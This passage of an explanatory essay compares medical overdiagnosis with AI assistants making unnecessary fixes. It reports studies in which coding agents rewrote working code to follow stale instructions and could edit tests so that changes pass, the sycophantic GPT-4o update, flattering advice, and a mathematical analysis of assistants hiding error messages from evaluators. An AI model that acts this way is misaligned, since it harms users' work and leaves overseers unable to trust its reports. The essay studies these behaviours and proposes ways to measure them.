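The main difference from medicine is that code can be copied, restored and run again, so the shop owner, or a programmer she trusts, could test the fix. Running the old function with zero parcels would show whether the reported bug existed. Comparing both versions' results on last year's bills would expose the rounding. She could also have the new code record each bill that arrives on a day with no parcels. If it has recorded none after a year, she has not needed the fix so far.

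A surgeon has no equivalent of that note, whereas a programmer can keep the protection and still count how often it was needed.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects that contained out-of-date written instructions. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match those instructions, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored each project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote the existing code. Codex CLI stopped doing so when the researchers added one sentence to its instructions.

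Restoring the original tests matters because an agent can edit tests as well as code. If it changes both, the new tests may pass even though something that used to work no longer does.

Users can't always tell whether a fix was needed by running the old version. Some fixes close a gap that an attacker might use, and a year without an attack doesn't prove that there would never have been one. With such a fix, the user is in nearly the same position as the patient, because whether it was needed depends on events that have not happened yet. After several months, other code may also depend on the new version, so restoring the old one could cause problems.

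The larger obstacle is that people have little reason to check. The shop owner believes the problem is solved. Comparing the two versions would take extra time, and she may not know how to do it. Gloaguen and colleagues note that some teams now let agents submit changes without human review, in which case there may be nobody to notice an unnecessary fix. Unlike overdiagnosed cases, many unnecessary fixes would be found if somebody looked.

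### Help that nobody can rerun

AI assistants also give advice about situations that cannot be restored to an earlier state. Suppose a man asks whether his girlfriend's short replies mean that she is losing interest. The assistant warns him that they may be drifting apart and suggests a serious conversation. They talk, and a month later they are happy. He believes the advice saved the relationship.

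The conversation may have helped, but they might have sorted things out without it, or she might just have been busy at work. He can't know how the month would have gone if they hadn't talked. He can ask her whether anything was wrong, whereas a surgeon can't ask whether a tumour would have caused harm. But by the time she answers, the conversation may have changed how she feels. It may also have done harm he doesn't see, if she now wonders why he doubted her.

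A rewritten letter is easier to judge until it is sent. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to improve her job application letter. She can compare the two versions, show both to a friend and keep her own if she prefers it. But if she sends the new one and gets an interview, she can't find out whether the original would have got her one too.

The tests of unnecessary edits described above all used code, so their rates may not apply to letters or personal advice. Researchers could study job application letters by randomly assigning applicants to send either their original or an AI's rewrite, then comparing how many interviews each group gets. This would estimate how many extra interviews the rewrites led to, but an applicant who got an interview still wouldn't know whether the rewrite was the reason.

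## Whether thanks for unnecessary fixes reinforce them

A grateful patient can expand screening only by influencing other people, such as her friends, her doctor or a minister, while a grateful user may change an AI system more directly because companies can train it on people's approval. After the assistant rewrites the shop owner's function, she might press a thumbs-up button, keep the new code and come back the following week. All three responses could make needless rewrites more common.

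### How approval could change an AI system

Companies often train AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's responses and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things that can count towards the score. If people like the shop owner give a thumbs-up more often for a rewrite than for a message that the code is fine, and the company includes those ratings in the score, the next version of the model will probably rewrite more working code.

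People cannot rate every response a model writes in training, so companies also use preference models. A preference model learns from examples which responses people prefer, then scores new ones. If the people who supplied the examples mistook needless fixes for useful ones, the preference model will tend to repeat their mistake in conversations nobody has rated.

A coding tool could also learn from whether users accept its edits. Suppose training gives it 1 point for an accepted edit, −1 for a rejected one, and 0 for leaving the code alone. If users accept 84% of its edits, about the rate at which project maintainers accepted pull requests written with AI, an edit earns 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 points on average. Under this rule, the tool gains by suggesting any edit that is more likely than not to be accepted, even if nobody needs it. A heavier penalty for rejection would make the tool more selective,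 but it would discourage only the edits that users recognise as bad.

Users' approval can influence which version of a model a company releases, as well as how the company trains it. Before OpenAI launches a new version, it runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. It then looks at users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they use the product. A company that never trained on ratings could still choose the version that makes more needless fixes, because users liked it better.

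Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask users for ratings, from ChatGPT to a tool that writes descriptions for eBay listings. They regard user feedback as a cheap way to monitor and improve AI models, but note that it is hard to tell from a simple vote for or against what the person was judging. The shop owner's thumbs-up could mean that she needed the fix, liked the explanation or was relieved.

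### The GPT-4o update

In one case, users' approval probably helped make an AI model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

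Approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' doubts, which it later described as "the wrong call".

An A/B test compares similar groups of people, so OpenAI had the control group that a single patient lacks. But the test measured whether people liked the model, and they could like it more without being better off. The American physicians who preferred the screening test with better five-year survival relied on a figure that can also improve without patients being better off.

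OpenAI corrected the update within days, whereas PSA guidelines took decades to change. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. So users' reactions helped expose the problem as well as cause it. An update that led the model to make more needless fixes might last longer, because a needless fix looks like a solved problem, while flattery can be embarrassingly obvious.

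### How people rate flattering advice

An experiment can isolate the effect of flattery on ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two, randomly assigning the type of AI response each participant received. In one, 804 people read about a personal dispute in which most human commentators had blamed the narrator, then read an AI response that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the commentators. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

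In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But the sycophancy may have harmed them. In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

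Each participant in the 2025 paper's two experiments saw only one kind of response, just as the shop owner sees only one repair. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or that person's point of view. Someone who read both kinds might have noticed the omission and preferred the more critical response, but the experiments did not test this.

A taste for flattery might not lead to more unnecessary fixes. A flattering assistant tells people they were right, whereas an unnecessary fix implies that something was wrong with their work. If the shop owner mostly likes to hear that her code is fine, training on her approval could even reduce unnecessary fixes.

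The risk is greater if the request already assumes a problem, as the out-of-date bug reports in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests did. An assistant has to contradict the report to leave the code alone, and one trained to be agreeable would be less likely to do that. The overall effect of training on approval may therefore depend on how often people ask "can you fix this?" rather than "is this all right?"

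### What users approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort a user's life:

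- **Beliefs:** Claude might lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming that relatives are spying on him.
- **Values:** the user lets Claude make moral judgements for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that Claude has written word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. The findings therefore mostly concern personal advice and may not apply to code.

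Some transcripts contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude.

To find out what users approved of, the researchers examined a separate set of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

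| Kind of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average for all three |
| User had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User had made a moral judgement or acted against their own values, often with regret | Well below average |

This is consistent with the popularity paradox. A user who still believes the false story has no reason to complain, and one of the researchers' summaries of such conversations includes thanks to Claude for "saving the day". Ratings fell where users could see that something had gone wrong, which is the kind of negative feedback that Ransohoff and colleagues found missing from prostate screening.

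But the contrast is partly circular. The classifiers identified harmful actions largely from expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to give low ratings. They identified false beliefs partly from users saying they were convinced, and convinced people are likely to be pleased. Users who acted on bad advice and never regretted it would be missing from the group with low ratings. So the table can't show whether acting on advice makes people better judges of it.

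Sharma and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Users who chose to leave a rating may differ from those who didn't. The classifiers also made mistakes, although more than 95% of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's. Still, the pattern was similar across all subjects of conversation, and ratings would probably have been lower if users had noticed and disliked these distortions.

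The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while conversations with the potential to distort also became more common. The researchers could not explain the second trend, which might reflect new models, a change in who left ratings or a greater willingness to confide in Claude. The ratings may have risen for good reasons, such as more capable models, but a company that looked only at approval would have seen improvement and missed the rise in potentially distorting conversations.

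The evidence on popularity is mixed. In months when mental health made up a larger share of the rated conversations, more of those conversations had the potential to distort (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The researchers warn that many things could produce these correlations. The software figure is not evidence that programmers are drawn to this kind of help.

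### Whether a preference model passes the problem on

Raw ratings would seem to reward these conversations, but companies don't have to train on raw ratings. So Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic-style training uses to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a distorting response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest from varying numbers of them. Picking from more responses selects more strongly for whatever the preference model scores highly, so if it rewarded distortion, the share of distorting responses among its picks should have risen with the number available. The share hardly changed.

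In one example, a user who was tired, hungry and behind on a report asked the AI to "just decide". The preference model gave 0.838 to a response that told the user exactly what to do and −0.139 to one that gave much the same advice but handed the decision back. Many people would also prefer the first response. The example shows how hard it is to say when help becomes harmful, and the researchers admit that the AI system they used to classify responses sometimes classified similar ones differently.

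The result suggests that users' approval can have only a weak effect on the model's behaviour if other goals also shape the score. It doesn't show that the effect is always weak. The prompts were artificial, and training can change a model much more than choosing among 32 responses does. The test also didn't include code, so the preference model might still favour needless fixes to code.

### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

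Even a sincere and careful evaluator can teach an AI system the wrong lesson if she can't see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide any error message from the evaluator, who sees only a log.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 points to the evaluator if she sees the error, and −6 if the assistant hides it, because she would rather know. If the assistant never tries to install the program, that is worth 0. When the log is empty, she can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values an empty log at (−6 + 0) ÷ 2 = −3.

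| What happened | True value | What she sees | Value she gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation failed and the error was visible | −5 | An error | −5 |
| The installation failed and the assistant hid the error | −6 | An empty log | −3 |
| The assistant did not try | 0 | An empty log | −3 |

The hidden failure is one point worse than the visible one, but she rates it two points better. A standard formula turns this difference into the chance that she prefers the hidden failure when she compares the two:

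chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference))

With a difference of 2, the chance is about 88%. The training process infers her values from such choices, so it learns that hidden errors are better. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only measures her mistaken values more precisely. Hiding errors stops being an advantage only if she thinks an empty log means a hidden failure more than five-sixths of the time.

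Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If training on her choices leads to behaviour that is worse than the best available, and the best behaviour would have satisfied her less, the AI system must be doing one or both of two things. It may be making her overestimate its results more than she otherwise would, which they call deceptive inflation. It may also be giving up some real value so that she underestimates its results less, which they call overjustification. For example, an assistant might fill the log with messages the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work.

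An unnecessary fix can do both. This example applies their approach to the shop owner, with numbers that are not theirs. Suppose her code has no fault that matters. A careful check that changes nothing is worth 5 points to her and no check is worth 0, but in both cases the assistant tells her the code is fine. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant checked, she values that message at 3 points.

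Suppose the assistant checks carefully and then adds a needless rewrite. This is worth 4, because the extra code will cause her some trouble later. But she can see that the assistant has done some work, and the rewrite looks like a needed repair, which would be worth 8. If she thinks there is an even chance that she needed it, she values it at 6, the average of the two. She therefore rates the rewrite three points higher than leaving the code alone, although leaving it alone would have been better.

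More trust in the assistant would not solve this. Even if she were certain that it had checked her code, she would value the message at only 5. She would prefer the message to the rewrite only if she thought the chance that she had needed the rewrite was below one in four.

Knowing how often such rewrites are unnecessary would help her. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew exactly how an AI system behaves and what usually follows could rate it correctly on average without seeing what it did in any one case. Estimates of overdiagnosis help health officials in a similar way.

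### Possible remedies

Lang and colleagues tested one remedy in four simulated cases, giving the training process a precise description of what the evaluator could see and what she would believe about the rest. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of the four cases, while the adjusted version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to guarantee it. The simulations had only a few possible actions and an evaluator whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly, whereas a company would have to estimate what millions of users believe about work they never saw.

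A simpler idea is to ask for ratings after people have seen how things turned out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no test of this approach. Sharma and colleagues also recommend training on long-term outcomes.

Delayed ratings should catch harm that becomes visible with time. A man who sends an AI-written message may be pleased with it on Monday and regret it by Friday. If the shop owner's accounts are wrong at the end of the year and she traces the error to the rewrite, she too will lower her rating.

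But waiting does not show people what would have happened otherwise. If no courier bill ever arrives on a day without parcels, the program won't have crashed, so after a year she may be even happier with the needless fix. The prostate patients in the German survey had much longer to reconsider, yet few regretted their decision.

A company could test whether a type of fix is needed by leaving some code untouched as a control. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 fixes for low-risk code whose owners have agreed to take part. The company applies 500, chosen at random, and only records the rest. After a year, the predicted fault has occurred in 15 of the untouched programs and in none of the fixed ones, so the fixes prevented trouble in about 3% of cases. If the 500 fixes also introduced 20 new faults, they probably did more harm than good, even if many users thanked the assistant for them.

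This kind of trial would be easier to run than a screening trial, because users could repair most of the untouched programs as soon as something went wrong. It would be unsuitable for security fixes, where a single failure could be disastrous.

Companies could also have experts check a small sample of fixes thoroughly, including by running the old code, and compare their verdicts with users' ratings. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive, fully informed evaluations with many cheap ones. If users gave high ratings to fixes the experts judged needless, companies would know not to reward those ratings.

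Other safeguards apply at launch. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests looked good. The UK screening committee similarly put trial results above public support. Such a rule works only if somebody measures the relevant harm, and a test for sycophancy might not detect needless fixes.

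### The conditions for a loop

Five conditions help to sustain the popularity paradox in screening. Some of them also apply to AI fixes, but usually less completely.

| Condition | Screening | AI fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see what would have happened otherwise | Yes, once a patient has had treatment | Often avoidable for code, because people can run the old version, but few have a reason to; usually true of personal advice |
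| People give thanks for action | Largely, though normal results also bring relief | Likely when a fix seems to solve a problem, but people may resent help they did not ask for |
| Thanks lead to more of the same | Plausible, through patients, doctors and politicians, but nobody knows how strongly | Possible through ratings and launch decisions; the GPT-4o case concerned flattery |
| There is no control group | True for each patient, but trials supply one for the population | True for most users; A/B tests supply one, but may measure only approval |
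| Harm comes late or stays hidden | Side effects can appear soon, but patients never learn that treatment was unnecessary | Varies from an error the same afternoon to one that nobody traces to the fix |

None of the studies described here tested whether training a model on users' thanks for unnecessary fixes leads it to make more of them. Gloaguen and colleagues counted needless changes to code but did not measure whether users were grateful for them. Cheng and colleagues measured approval but did not train a model on it. OpenAI trained on approval, but it changed several things at once, and the visible result was flattery.

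To measure the loop, researchers could train one of two copies of the same coding assistant on users' ratings and accepted edits. They would then give both copies programs that need no repair and count the changes each one makes. If the trained copy made more changes, and the gap grew over several rounds of training, users' thanks would be reinforcing unnecessary fixes.
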